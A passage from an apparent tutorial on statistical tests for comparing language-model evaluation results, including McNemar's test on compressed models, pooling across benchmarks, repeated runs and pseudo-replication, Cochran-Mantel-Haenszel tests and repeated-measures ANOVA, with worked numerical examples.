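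| Mistral, 4-bit weights | 1,235 | 1,454 | −0.87 | 10.6% | 0.00001 |
| Llama 8B base model, pruned | 2,325 | 2,981 | −2.59 | 21.0% | < 10⁻¹⁸ |

Repeating the same command changed the outcome on 331 questions. All but three were in the maths benchmark, where the model writes out a solution and one different token can alter everything after it. The changes split almost evenly between right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right, and none of the four reruns gave a p-value near 0.05.

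The test is most useful for the 8-bit cache on the 8B model, where the drop is only 0.79 points and could easily be mistaken for luck, especially since three of the six benchmarks had no drop at all. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split of 1,042 gains to 1,241 losses or worse would happen about 1.7 times in 100,000. The standard error is 0.19 points, so the 95% interval for the drop runs from about 0.4 to 1.2 points. Ignoring the pairing would raise the standard error to 0.44 points and the one-sided p-value to about 0.04, which is much weaker evidence from the same answers.

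The evidence for the 70B model with an 8-bit cache is less convincing. Kübler and colleagues conclude from this result that their method can confidently detect a drop of just 0.3 points. But the one-sided p-value of 0.025 corresponds to a two-sided value of 0.050, and the 95% interval runs from almost zero to 0.57 points. The study included 13 compressed models, so one result like this could well be due to chance. Still, the 8-bit cache clearly hurt the 8B model, so a small loss on the 70B model is plausible.

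A significant result also does not show what caused a drop in accuracy. The 70B model with 4-bit weights fell from 57% to 18%, with 9,383 losses and 1,380 gains. The drop was much smaller when the team spot-checked this version in different software, so they suspect a bug in the original serving software.

### Why fixed thresholds fail

Many engineers judge a compressed model by a rule of thumb. Kübler and colleagues compare their test with two such rules from Dutta and colleagues' *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024). A model has degraded under the first rule if its accuracy falls by more than 2 points, and under the second if at least 5% of its answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

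With the 2-point rule, an engineer would catch the pruned model and the broken 70B version but miss every other drop in the table, including the 1.73-point drop with 4-bit weights, for which the evidence is overwhelming. A lower threshold would not solve the problem, because accuracy on a small benchmark can easily change by half a point through luck. On the older processors, the 8B model improved by 0.53 points on a benchmark of 756 questions, or four more correct answers.

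The 5% rule produces errors in both directions. The 8B model in 8-bit floating point would count as degraded because it changed on 8.7% of questions, but it had 11 more gains than losses, and its 95% interval rules out a drop of more than about 0.3 points. Three other compressed models would also fail the rule without significant evidence of a drop. The 70B model with 8-bit integers would pass because only 4.2% of its answers changed, even though its p-value was about 1 in 100,000.

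A count of changed answers omits how the changes split between losses and gains, and the two 70B models in the table are the clearest example. One has 847 discordant pairs and the other 848, but the first has 123 more losses than gains and the second only 58 more. As a result, their p-values differ by a factor of almost 2,000.

A drop must also be larger for the test to detect it when more pairs are discordant. Three models in the table have p-values between 1 and 2 in 100,000, but their drops are 0.61, 0.79 and 0.87 points, with 4.2%, 9.0% and 10.6% of pairs discordant, respectively. No single accuracy threshold therefore suits every model and benchmark.

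Both rules can be useful for other purposes. A company may accept a real drop of 0.8 points if the model becomes much cheaper, and a threshold for acceptable losses is a reasonable way to express that. The share of changed answers matters to a customer whose product depends on particular answers staying the same. That share was three times as high for the 8B model in 8-bit floating point as in any of the reruns, so the model behaved differently even though it was not measurably worse.

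### How to combine six benchmarks

The p-values above come from a *pooled* test, which adds up the gains and losses from all six benchmarks. Every question has the same weight, so MMLU-Pro makes up almost half of the total. The pooled test has the most power when a change slightly lowers accuracy on every benchmark, but gains on one benchmark can cancel losses on another.

Kübler and colleagues also use a *max drop* test, which is based on the benchmark with the strongest evidence of damage. For each benchmark, they divide the excess of losses over gains by the square root of the number of discordant pairs. For the 8B model with an 8-bit cache, the largest value comes from the maths benchmark, which had 448 losses and 347 gains:

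(448 − 347)/√795 = 3.6

On a single benchmark chosen in advance, a value this large would have a probability of about 0.0002. But the highest of six values is likely to be large even without any damage, so the team simulated all six benchmarks with fair coin tosses and recorded the highest value each time. The resulting p-value is 0.0009.

The third option is *Fisher's method*, which combines the six p-values. It multiplies the sum of their natural logarithms by −2 and compares the result with a chi-square distribution with 12 degrees of freedom (two per benchmark). For example, if all six benchmarks had a p-value of 0.1, none would be significant alone, but the combined p-value would be 0.006.

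In simulations with up to 20 benchmarks, the pooled test had the most power, as expected, when 52% of the discordant pairs on every benchmark were losses. The max drop test, also as expected, had the most power when 58% of the discordant pairs on one benchmark were losses and the other benchmarks were unaffected. Fisher's method came between them in both cases.

The pruned model is a real example of gains cancelling losses. It got much worse at maths and on MMLU-Pro, but on the 756-question benchmark it had 124 gains and 63 losses, an improvement of 8 percentage points. In the pooled test, those gains offset some of the losses, and the p-value is about 10⁻¹⁹. They hardly affect Fisher's method, which gives about 10⁻³⁵. Both p-values are very strong evidence of a difference, but neither shows that the model improved on one of the benchmarks.

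The conclusion for the 8B model with 8-bit weights depends on the method. The model had 549 gains and 577 losses overall, for a pooled p-value of 0.21. But on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it had 4 gains and 17 losses, so the max drop test and Fisher's method both give p-values of about 0.01.

Kübler and colleagues call a model degraded if any of the three p-values is below 0.05, which includes this model. That rule guarantees only that the false-positive rate stays below 15%, though it was usually lower in their simulations. A researcher who wants a 5% guarantee can require at least one p-value to be below 0.0167. Under that threshold, the 8B model with 8-bit weights would still count as degraded, but the 70B model with an 8-bit cache would not.

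Max drop and Fisher's method also depend on what counts as a benchmark. If a researcher splits MMLU-Pro into its subjects, their p-values change, while the pooled p-value stays the same. The researcher should therefore choose both the method and the grouping before seeing the results.

### Leaving out questions that never change

Because the test uses only discordant pairs, Kübler and colleagues recommend removing questions that are unlikely to produce any. If we could keep only the 2,283 discordant questions for the 8B model with an 8-bit cache, there would still be 199 more losses than gains. The p-value would be the same, but the drop would be 8.7 points instead of 0.79.

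The team couldn't know in advance which questions would be discordant, so they estimated this for a version of MMLU-Pro in which the model writes out its answers. They ran the original 8B model ten times with some randomness (temperature 0.3) and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. The paper reports 5,604 such questions, but its results are for a remaining set of 6,807, which implies that the team removed 5,225.

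| Comparison with the original 8B model | Discordant pairs, all 12,032 questions | Discordant pairs, remaining 6,807 questions | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 2,472 | 2,116 | 86% |
| 8-bit cache | 1,864 | 1,662 | 89% |

If the removed pairs split between gains and losses in the same way as the rest, the excess of losses over gains, measured in standard deviations, shrinks by only 6 or 7%. A random sample of 6,807 questions would reduce it by about 25%. However, selecting the questions takes ten runs on all 12,032, or about 120,000 answers. Each later test of a compressed model needs about 5,200 fewer answers, so it takes about 23 such tests to make up for the selection runs.

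Removing these questions also means that the score no longer describes performance on MMLU-Pro, because the easiest and hardest questions are missing. A drop of one point on the full benchmark could become 1.8 points on the remaining set. The planning problems that Sonnet 4.6 translated show the same effect. An error in the benchmark's templates garbled 58 of the 300 problems, and every model failed all 58 with every method. Without them, the p-value for the self-review would not change, but the model's accuracy before the review would be 98.8% instead of 79.7%.

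The method works well for testing compression because compression mostly affects questions that were already borderline for the model. It would be a poor choice for testing a tool such as a calculator or a search engine, because a model may solve problems with the tool that it failed ten times out of ten without the tool, and the method would remove those problems.

### An intervention meant to help

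Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, used McNemar's test to evaluate a method meant to improve accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter model answered each maths question five times. The team trained a second model, with 3 billion parameters, to read all five answers and produce a final one, instead of taking the usual majority vote. On 2,563 questions from five benchmarks, the test comparing the two methods gave a p-value of 5.8 × 10⁻²⁵.

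The paper does not report how many questions only the trained model got right (gains) or only the vote got right (losses), but we can infer both. The accuracies on the five benchmarks imply that the trained model got 128 more questions right than the vote did. With that difference, 149 gains and 21 losses would give a two-sided exact p-value of 5.8 × 10⁻²⁵, so these are presumably the counts, or about seven gains for every loss.

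The counts also give a better idea of the size of the effect. Qi and colleagues report that average accuracy rose 6.5 points, from 49.7% to 56.1%. That average gives each benchmark equal weight, although one has 1,319 questions and another only 30. Over all 2,563 questions, the improvement is 5.0 points, with a 95% interval from 4.0 to 6.0.

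## What changes when each task is run several times?

The comparisons so far used one run per task in each condition, and a single run can easily mislead. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and files, on a set of 45 hard tasks. When the same model ran twice in the same harness, typically 13% of the tasks changed outcome, compared with 14% when the two runs used different harnesses. Most of the discordant pairs in a comparison of two harnesses would therefore probably have appeared even if the harness had stayed the same.

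Researchers reduce this noise by running each task several times, especially when they have few tasks. Kübler and colleagues note that in autumn 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis ran 30 competition maths problems ten times each, but the 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro only once.

With several runs, each task has a success rate between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or a fail. Suppose a researcher gives a model ten tasks and runs each one five times without a tool and five times with it. These invented results will serve as a second example:

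| Task | Passes without the tool | Passes with the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | +4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | +4 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 6 | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 25 of 50 (50%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | +10 |

McNemar's test needs a two-by-two table in which every task is a gain, a loss or a tie. The model passed Task 5 in two of five runs without the tool and one of five with it, so the task doesn't fit into any of the four cells. A researcher could still use the test by entering every run separately or reducing each task to a single verdict, but both options have serious problems.

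### Entering every run separately

*Stacking* means putting all 50 pairs of runs into one table, with run 1 without the tool matched to run 1 with it, run 2 to run 2, and so on. But the run numbers are arbitrary, so the researcher could renumber the runs without changing any run's result.

Renumbering the runs changes the table. On task 7, the model passed three of five runs in each condition. If the passing runs have the same numbers in both conditions, the task adds no discordant pairs. If they overlap as little as possible, it adds two gains and two losses. The counts for tasks 3 and 5 also depend on the numbering. Over all ten tasks, the same results can give from 11 gains and 1 loss (exact p = 0.006) to 15 gains and 5 losses (p = 0.041). The gains always exceed the losses by 10, the difference in total passes, but the number of discordant pairs depends partly on the arbitrary numbering.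 A researcher who tried several numberings could report the one with the lowest p-value.

The numbering problem disappears if the repeated runs of a task vary in the same way under each condition, so that every run has a specific counterpart. In *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?*, Chacón Sartori (2026) asked models to change small programs by editing the bits of the compiled file. Half of the prompts included a listing that shows those bits as readable instructions. For each of 100 tasks, every model received five prompts with different amounts of information about the source code, each with and without the listing. Each pair therefore joins two runs with the same source information, and a McNemar test on a model's 500 pairs does not depend on how the runs are numbered.

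The five pairs for a task are still not independent, because they come from the same task. Chacón Sartori acknowledges this and also counts how many tasks gain and how many lose. The dependence hardly matters for one of the six models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Its success rate rose from 48% to 98%, and with a rise that large, the standard error would be at most about 9 points even if only the 100 tasks were treated as independent. The dependence matters more for smaller effects, which are closer in size to the possible standard error.

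### Reducing each task to one verdict

A *majority verdict* counts a task as passed if at least three of its five runs passed. In the example, tasks 6 to 10 pass without the tool, and tasks 2, 4 and 6 to 10 pass with it. There are 2 gains and no losses, so the exact p-value is 0.5.

This verdict does not depend on how the researcher numbers the runs, but it discards most of the information from the extra runs. It hides the improvements on tasks 6 and 8 and the decline on task 5. A task that went from two passes to three would count as much as one that went from none to five.

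Majority verdicts also distort the size of an effect. If a tool raises a task's success probability from 50% to 70%, the chance of a majority pass rises by 34 points, from 50% to 84%. If the tool raises it from 10% to 30%, the same improvement, the chance of a majority pass rises by only 15 points. Suppose a tool raises half of the tasks from 50% to 70% and lowers the other half from 30% to 10%. The expected share of tasks with a majority pass then rises by 9 points, although the tool's average effect on the success probability is zero.

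Other verdicts answer questions that some users really have. Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson, in *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, give each model three scores. *Accuracy* is the share of all runs that are correct, *correctness potential* is the share of tasks with at least one correct run, and *consistent correctness* is the share of tasks on which every run is correct. In the example, these scores change by very different amounts:

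| Score | Without the tool | With the tool | Gains and losses | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that pass | 50% | 70% | does not apply | does not apply |
| Tasks where most runs pass | 50% | 70% | 2 and 0 | 0.5 |
| Tasks where any run passes | 90% | 90% | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| Tasks where all runs pass | 20% | 60% | 4 and 0 | 0.125 |

"Any run passes" is the relevant score for a programmer who can check each attempt automatically and retry until one works. "All runs pass" matters more when a single failure is expensive, as with an agent that issues refunds. The tool in the example seems to make the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes, without helping it solve new ones.

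Real interventions can produce this pattern too. Honarvar and colleagues tested 22 models at their default temperature and at temperature 0. Temperature 0 made some models more consistent but mostly had little or no effect on accuracy or correctness potential.

Both scores also depend on K. A task with a 20% chance of success on each run has a 67% chance of at least one pass in five runs and 89% in ten. A comparison is therefore fair only if both conditions have the same number of runs. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) shows this dependence by reporting *pass^k*, the estimated chance that k attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks, for every k from 1 to 5. In our example, pass^1 rises from 50% to 70% with the tool, pass^2 from 33% to 63%, and pass^5 from 20% to 60%.

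None of these verdicts can replace the success rate if the question is whether the tool makes a typical run more likely to pass.

### Why more runs are not more tasks

Kübler and colleagues argue against stacking with an extreme case. Imagine that the researcher with the 100-task example repeats the whole experiment until there are five runs per condition, at temperature 0, and that every outcome is the same each time. The stacked table then has 90 gains and 35 losses instead of 18 and 7:

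χ² = (90 − 35)²/125 = 24.2

This is five times the original 4.84, and the p-value is below one in a million, although the reruns added no more information than entering every task twice did. With enough reruns, any excess of gains over losses would reach any chosen level of significance.

Statisticians call this mistake *pseudo-replication*, which means treating repeated measurements of the same thing as independent observations. It affects confidence intervals as well as tests. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) warns against calculating a standard error from all K × N answers as if each were a separate question, because answers to the same question are not independent.

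The error can be large. The data-engineering study ran each of 15 tasks five times per condition. Intervals based on tasks were typically about 1.5 times as wide as intervals based on individual attempts. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so the 75 attempts gave only as much information as about 33 independent ones (75/1.5²). The study therefore counts each task as one independent observation, making the task its *unit of analysis*.

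Kübler and colleagues do the same by averaging the runs first, so that each task contributes one success rate per condition. They applied this to OpenAI's evaluation package for its open GPT-OSS models, which runs every question 24 times, eight at each of three levels of reasoning effort. Limiting the 20-billion-parameter model to 32,000 tokens of context cut its accuracy from 65.6% to 58.6%, and a test on the averaged scores gave a one-sided p-value of 0.00001. When they reran the unmodified model, accuracy was half a percentage point higher and the p-value for a decline was 0.76.

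### What stacking does test

The argument from identical reruns is convincing if the researcher wants to know whether the tool would help on other tasks, but less so if the question is whether it changed anything on the tasks tested. Five failures without the tool and five passes with it are much better evidence of a change on a task than one failure and one pass.

Miller's formula for the variance of a paired difference shows where the two questions separate. With K runs per condition, the variance is

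(ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K)/N

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the prediction noise, the average run-to-run variance in each condition. ω² measures how much the true change in success probability varies across tasks. It is a form of data noise, so more runs per task do not reduce it.

Under the per-task null, the change is zero on every task, so ω² is zero. Only prediction noise remains, and it is independent across independent runs. Each discordant pair is again equally likely to favor either model, independently of the other pairs, whichever task it came from. The stacked McNemar test is therefore valid for the per-task null, provided the researcher fixed the numbering of the runs without looking at the results.

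The runs have to be independent. Five copies of a cached answer count as one run, and a shared random seed or a server problem that affected all five runs in one condition would also make the evidence look stronger than it is.

Under the average null, only the mean change is zero, so ω² can be large, and stacking ignores it. Suppose two kinds of task are equally common. The model always passes one kind with the tool and always fails it without the tool, and the reverse is true for the other kind, so the tool has no effect on average. A researcher who draws ten tasks at random might easily get seven of the kind that the tool helps with. With five runs per condition, the stacked table would then have 35 gains and 15 losses (exact p = 0.007).

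With ten tasks, a split of 7 to 3 or worse, in either direction, happens 34% of the time. The stacked test would therefore reject the average null in about a third of such experiments, although its nominal false-positive rate is 5%. More runs raise the actual rate further. With 20 runs per condition, it reaches 75%, because even a split of 6 to 4 produces 120 gains and 80 losses, which is a significant difference.

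With one run per condition, the researcher could do the same calculation for either null hypothesis. With several runs, the researcher has to choose.

### Comparing the runs within each task

The *Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test* can test the per-task null without matching individual runs. For each task, it compares all the runs with the tool to all the runs without it, then adds up the results across tasks. Statisticians developed it for data in groups, or *strata*, such as patients from several hospitals, and here each task is a stratum.

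Task 2 passed once in five runs without the tool and five times in five runs with it, for a total of six passes in ten runs. If the tool makes no difference, any five of the ten runs are equally likely to be the ones with the tool, so we would expect three of the six passes to be among them. There were five, an excess of 2. In general, for a task with m passes in ten runs, five per condition, the number of passes with the tool has expected value m/2 and variance m(10 − m)/36. For task 2, the variance is 6 × 4/36 = 0.67.

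| Task | Passes in all 10 runs | Expected with the tool | Observed with the tool | Excess | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 | +2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | +2 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 5 | +1 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 9 | 4.5 | 5 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
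| Total | 60 | 30 | 35 | +5 | 3.72 |

The test statistic is the square of the total excess divided by the total variance:

χ² = 5²/3.72 = 6.72

With one degree of freedom, this gives a p-value of about 0.01, but the chi-square distribution is only an approximation with so few runs. An exact calculation, which counts every way of assigning the ten runs of each task to the two conditions, gives 0.018. Neither p-value depends on how the researcher numbered the runs.

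Tasks 1, 9 and 10 add nothing to either total, because the model always failed or always passed them. They correspond to ties in McNemar's test, which is the special case with one run per condition. Each discordant pair then has an excess of +½ or −½ and a variance of ¼, so the formula becomes (b − c)²/(b + c).

We can also compute a ratio of gains to losses from repeated runs. For each task, we pair every run without the tool with every run that uses it, which makes 25 pairs per task and 250 in total. Of these, 68 are gains and 18 are losses, so the ratio is 3.8. This is the *Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio*, which estimates the factor by which the tool multiplies the odds of passing a task, assuming that factor is the same for every task.

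Researchers have begun to use the test for repeated runs of AI models. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) used it in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* to check whether a higher reasoning setting makes models better at a standard test of deliberate thinking. They compared the runs within each item, combined the results across items, and obtained p-values by reshuffling the runs within each item.

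*FlowPRO* (2026) uses the test for models that control robots. It compares a new training method with four others on four tasks and two base models, with 100 trials per method for each of the eight combinations of task and model. The new method won every comparison with a p-value below 0.001, and every 95% interval for the odds ratio lay above 1.4. With 800 trials per method, prediction noise is small, and there is strong evidence that the new method works better on those four tasks. But because there are only four, even another thousand trials on each would provide very little evidence about how the method would perform on a fifth.

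### What each null hypothesis allows a researcher to conclude

Rejecting the per-task null shows only that the tool changed the success probability of at least one task. The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test supports a somewhat stronger conclusion, because improvements on some tasks and declines on others cancel out in the total excess. If the average success probability on these ten tasks had stayed the same, a total as large as 5 would be unlikely. The researcher can reasonably say that the tool helped on these tasks overall, and that new runs on them would probably show the same.

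Because gains and losses cancel, the test can also miss real changes. If a tool fixed five tasks and broke five others, the total excess would be near zero and the p-value would be high, even though all ten tasks had changed. The table of individual tasks is worth publishing because it would show these changes.

To conclude that the tool would help on other tasks of the same kind, the researcher has to reject the average null using a test whose standard error includes the variation between tasks. The adjusted McNemar's test in *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* does this. For each task, it divides the difference between gains and losses by the number of pairs. It then squares the sum of these values and divides the result by the sum of their squares.

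For repeated runs, the difference for each task is just the change in its success rate, so this test does not depend on the numbering of the runs either. In the example, the changes are +0.8 for tasks 2 and 4, −0.2 for task 5, +0.4 for task 6, +0.2 for task 8, and zero for the rest. They add up to 2.0, and their squares add up to 1.52:

χ² = 2.0²/1.52 = 2.63

The p-value is about 0.10, compared with 0.01 in the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test. The approximation is rough with only ten tasks, but repeated-measures ANOVA, covered in the next section, gives a similar p-value, 0.11.

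With one run per condition, every change is +1, −1 or 0, and this formula also becomes (b − c)²/(b + c). McNemar's test therefore has two natural extensions to repeated runs, which agree when K is 1 and can differ greatly when it is larger. If each task in the 100-task example were run five times per condition with identical results, the adjusted statistic would stay at 4.84, because the success rates would not change, while the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel statistic would rise to 43.6. Both are reasonable, because the repeated runs would be excellent evidence that results on the 25 discordant tasks had really changed, but no evidence about whether another 100 tasks would favour the tool.

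In the ten-task example, the two p-values differ because the improvement is uneven across tasks. Tasks 2 and 4 account for 8 of the 10 extra passes, and five tasks did not change. The tool probably helped on tasks 2 and 4, but a new set of ten tasks might contain none like them, or several like task 5.

### A comparison in which the two answers disagree

*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) reports both kinds of test. It introduces PoolDPP, a method for choosing a varied set of answers from a larger pool. One experiment uses 100 questions about databases, each with two or three valid interpretations. A language model writes a pool of 200 candidate queries for each question, and each method picks three. The score is the share of valid interpretations they cover. Every question has 100 independently drawn pools, equivalent to 100 runs per task.

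One version of PoolDPP covered 24.4% of the interpretations. K-means, a standard method that sorts the candidates into clusters and picks one from each, covered 24.0%. The paper tests this difference in two ways. The *question-paired* test averages over the pools to get one difference per question, and the *pool-paired* test averages over the questions to get one difference per pool. Both tests randomly flip the signs of the 100 differences and repeat this 100,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the average is at least as far from zero as the real one.

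The question-paired p-value is 0.54, and the pool-paired p-value is below 0.00001.

These results are consistent with each other. The pool-paired test concerns only the average over these 100 questions, so, like the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, it does not account for data noise. Averaging over so many pools has almost eliminated prediction noise, and PoolDPP would very probably score higher again if the researchers drew new pools for the same questions. But the difference varies a lot between questions. The 95% interval over questions runs from −0.9 to +2.1 points, so K-means could well score higher on a new set of 100 questions.

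All 17 of the paper's comparisons on the database questions and school maths problems are significant at the 0.05 level when the differences are paired by pool, but only 9 are when they are paired by question. A reader who saw only the pool-paired tests would think every difference was well established, including several of less than one point.

The paper treats the question-paired test as primary, which seems right for a new method that other people will use on their own questions. Wang points out that on most benchmarks, people care about the underlying ability, not the specific questions.

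The per-task null is the better choice when the researcher only needs to know about the tasks being tested. For example, a company might have 40 reports that an agent must produce every week, and want to know whether a new prompt makes it more reliable at producing them. The researcher can answer this by running each report many times with both prompts and using the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test. The per-task null also suits an engineer who wants to know whether a software update has altered a model's behaviour at all, because a real change on any fixed set of tasks is enough to justify an investigation.

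## How does repeated-measures ANOVA compare success rates?

Repeated-measures ANOVA is the most common test of the average null when each task has a success rate in each condition. It comes from experiments on people. To find out whether coffee shortens reaction times, a psychologist can test each volunteer once with coffee and once without. Some people are much faster than others, but this does not matter if the psychologist compares each person only with themselves.

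In a language model experiment, tasks take the place of people. Tasks differ in difficulty as people differ in speed, but because every task is run under every condition, the researcher can remove those differences before comparing the conditions. The "repeated measures" are the measurements of one task under different conditions, not the five runs within a condition, which the researcher first averages into a single success rate.

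Differences in task difficulty are often the largest source of variation. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each with the same setup. It solved 10 tasks in every run and 83 in none, so only 35 had mixed results. The variance between runs of the same task was only 34% of the variance given by the usual formula, which treats every run as independent and equally likely to succeed.

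### Splitting the variation into parts

The ten-task example has 20 scores, one for each task in each condition. The simplest score is the number of passes out of five, since converting these counts to percentages would not change the test result.

The 20 scores average 3. The *total sum of squares* measures how much they vary. Subtracting 3 from each score, squaring the results and adding them up gives a total of 72. ANOVA splits this total into three parts.

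- **Tasks: 53.** Replace both scores of each task with the task's own average, such as 0 for task 1 and 5 for task 10, and repeat the calculation. This is the variation due to difficulty.
- **Condition: 5.** The average score is 2.5 without the tool and 3.5 with it. Each is 0.5 away from 3, and 20 × 0.5² = 5.
- **Residual: 14.** This is what remains after subtracting 53 and 5 from 72.

The residual measures how unevenly the scores changed across tasks. It would be zero if the tool had added one pass to every task, but the tool added four on task 2 and none on task 3, and removed one on task 5.

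To compare the parts, we divide each by its *degrees of freedom*, the number of values in it that can vary independently. The result is called a *mean square*. Ten task averages around a fixed overall average have 9 degrees of freedom, two condition averages have 1, and the residual has 9 × 1 = 9.

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 53 | 9 | 5.89 |
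| Condition | 5 | 1 | 5.00 |
| Residual | 14 | 9 | 1.56 |
| Total | 72 | 19 | |

The test statistic F is the mean square for the condition divided by the residual mean square:

F = 5/(14/9) = 3.21

If the tool had no average effect, F would typically be around 1. With 1 and 9 degrees of freedom, it would be 3.21 or higher about 11% of the time, so p = 0.11.

If the analysis ignored the tasks, their 53 units of variation would count as error. The error would then total 67 with 18 degrees of freedom, giving F = 1.34 and p = 0.26.

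A large gain on a few tasks lowers the p-value less than one might expect, because it also makes the changes in score less even across tasks. If the tool had added only two passes instead of four on each of tasks 2 and 4, the average improvement would fall from 20 points to 12, but F would only fall from 3.2 to 3.1.

### Why two conditions give a paired t-test

With two conditions, the same p-value comes from a simpler calculation, the *paired t-test*. It uses only the change on each task, which in passes is 0, +4, 0, +4, −1, +2, 0, +1, 0 and 0. The average change is 1 pass and the standard deviation is 1.76, so the standard error is 1.76/√10 = 0.56. The test statistic is the average divided by its standard error:

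t = 1/0.56 = 1.79

F is 3.21, the square of 1.79, and the p-value is again 0.11. Mandujano Reyes (2026) points out in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* that this holds for any comparison of two models, so repeated-measures ANOVA includes Miller's standard error for paired differences as a special case.

The t-test is usually better to report because it leads directly to a confidence interval. One pass out of five is 20 percentage points, and the standard error is 11.2 points. With only ten tasks, the standard deviation is uncertain, so the 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96, from about −5 to 45 points. The tool may nearly double the model's success rate on tasks like these or slightly reduce it.

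*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) prepares its data the same way. Each model in the main experiment ran each code-editing task 13 times with each kind of feedback. The analysis reduces the 13 runs to one share of correct edits, then takes one difference per task between the two kinds of feedback.

### Which variation to use as the yardstick

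Someone who skips the averaging step and gives the software all 100 runs, each scored 0 or 1, will get a more detailed table. The variation between runs of the same task in the same condition now appears separately:

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10.6 | 9 | 1.18 |
| Condition | 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Task × condition | 2.8 | 9 | 0.31 |
| Runs within tasks | 9.6 | 80 | 0.12 |
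| Total | 24.0 | 99 | |

The first three sums of squares are a fifth of the earlier ones because the unit is now a single run. "Task × condition" is the *interaction* between task and condition, and corresponds to the earlier residual.

The *error term* is the mean square in the denominator of F, and there are now two possible choices. Dividing by the interaction mean square gives F = 1.00/0.31 = 3.21 and p = 0.11, as before. Dividing by the mean square for variation between runs gives F = 1.00/0.12 = 8.33 and p = 0.005, for the same data and the same 20-point improvement.

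The choice depends on the null hypothesis. Under the per-task null, only prediction noise can make the two conditions differ, so the difference should be compared with the variation between runs. The p-value of 0.005 is then evidence that the tool changed the results on these ten tasks.

Under the average null, the tool's effect can also vary between tasks. This data noise raises the expected condition and interaction mean squares by the same amount, so their ratio stays around 1. It does not affect the variation between runs, so a researcher who divides the condition mean square by that variation will reject the average null too often, as with stacking.

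The interaction mean square is partly due to luck, since five runs do not measure a success probability exactly. Miller's formula for the variance of a paired difference lets us separate this prediction noise from real differences in how the tool affects each task. The changes in success rate have a variance of 0.124 across the ten tasks. Prediction noise accounts for 0.048 of this, and real differences account for the remaining 0.076, or about 60%. An F test of the interaction against the variation between runs gives 0.31/0.12 = 2.6 and p ≈ 0.01, so the tool's effect probably does differ between tasks.

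For the per-task null, the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test is safer than the F test. Its exact p-value on these data was 0.018, compared with 0.005 for the F test. ANOVA estimates the noise from the spread of runs within each task and condition, and many of these groups have no spread because the model passed all five runs. The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test pools both conditions for each task, which gives a larger estimate of the noise.

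Software will use the wrong error term if the user describes the data wrongly. With the formula `pass ~ task * condition`, R divides by the variation between runs, while adding `Error(task/condition)` to a model of the condition effect makes it divide by the interaction. Leaving the interaction out of the model doesn't fix this, because its variation is then mixed with that of the 100 runs, which gives F = 7.2 and p = 0.009 in the example. Averaging the runs first leaves only one error term.

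*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), which compares language models with people from different cultures, ran each prompt 190 times and treated each run as a separate participant. Because the models gave practically the same output every time, there was almost no variation between "participants", and the F values were much higher than in the study of real people. The paper describes these values as inflated and attributes them to repeated measurement of the same thing.

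### How close ANOVA is to McNemar's test

A researcher can also apply repeated-measures ANOVA to single runs, scoring a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. In the 100-task example, the changes are +1 on 18 tasks, −1 on 7 and 0 on 75. This gives F = 5.04 with 1 and 99 degrees of freedom, and p = 0.027. McNemar's chi-square was 4.84, with p = 0.028.

The two statistics differ only in how they estimate the noise. McNemar's test uses all 25 discordant pairs, b + c. ANOVA measures variation around the average improvement, so it first subtracts (b − c)²/N, here 1.21, and then makes a small adjustment for having estimated that average. As a result, each statistic determines the other:

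F = (N − 1)χ²/(N − χ²)

With 100 tasks and a chi-square of 4.84, this is 99 × 4.84/95.16 = 5.04.

Tate and Brown (1970) point out in *Note on the Cochran Q Test* that tasks with the same outcome in every condition affect F but not the chi-square statistic. If we removed the 75 unchanged tasks from the example, F would rise to 5.76 and McNemar's statistic would stay at 4.84. With 975 unchanged tasks instead of 75, F would fall to 4.86. The difference between the two statistics rarely matters on benchmarks of a few hundred tasks or more.

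The same formula connects the two tests when there are several runs per task. The adjusted McNemar statistic for the ten-task example was 2.63, and 9 × 2.63/(10 − 2.63) = 3.21, which is the F from the first table. The p-values are 0.10 for the adjusted McNemar test and 0.11 for the ANOVA.

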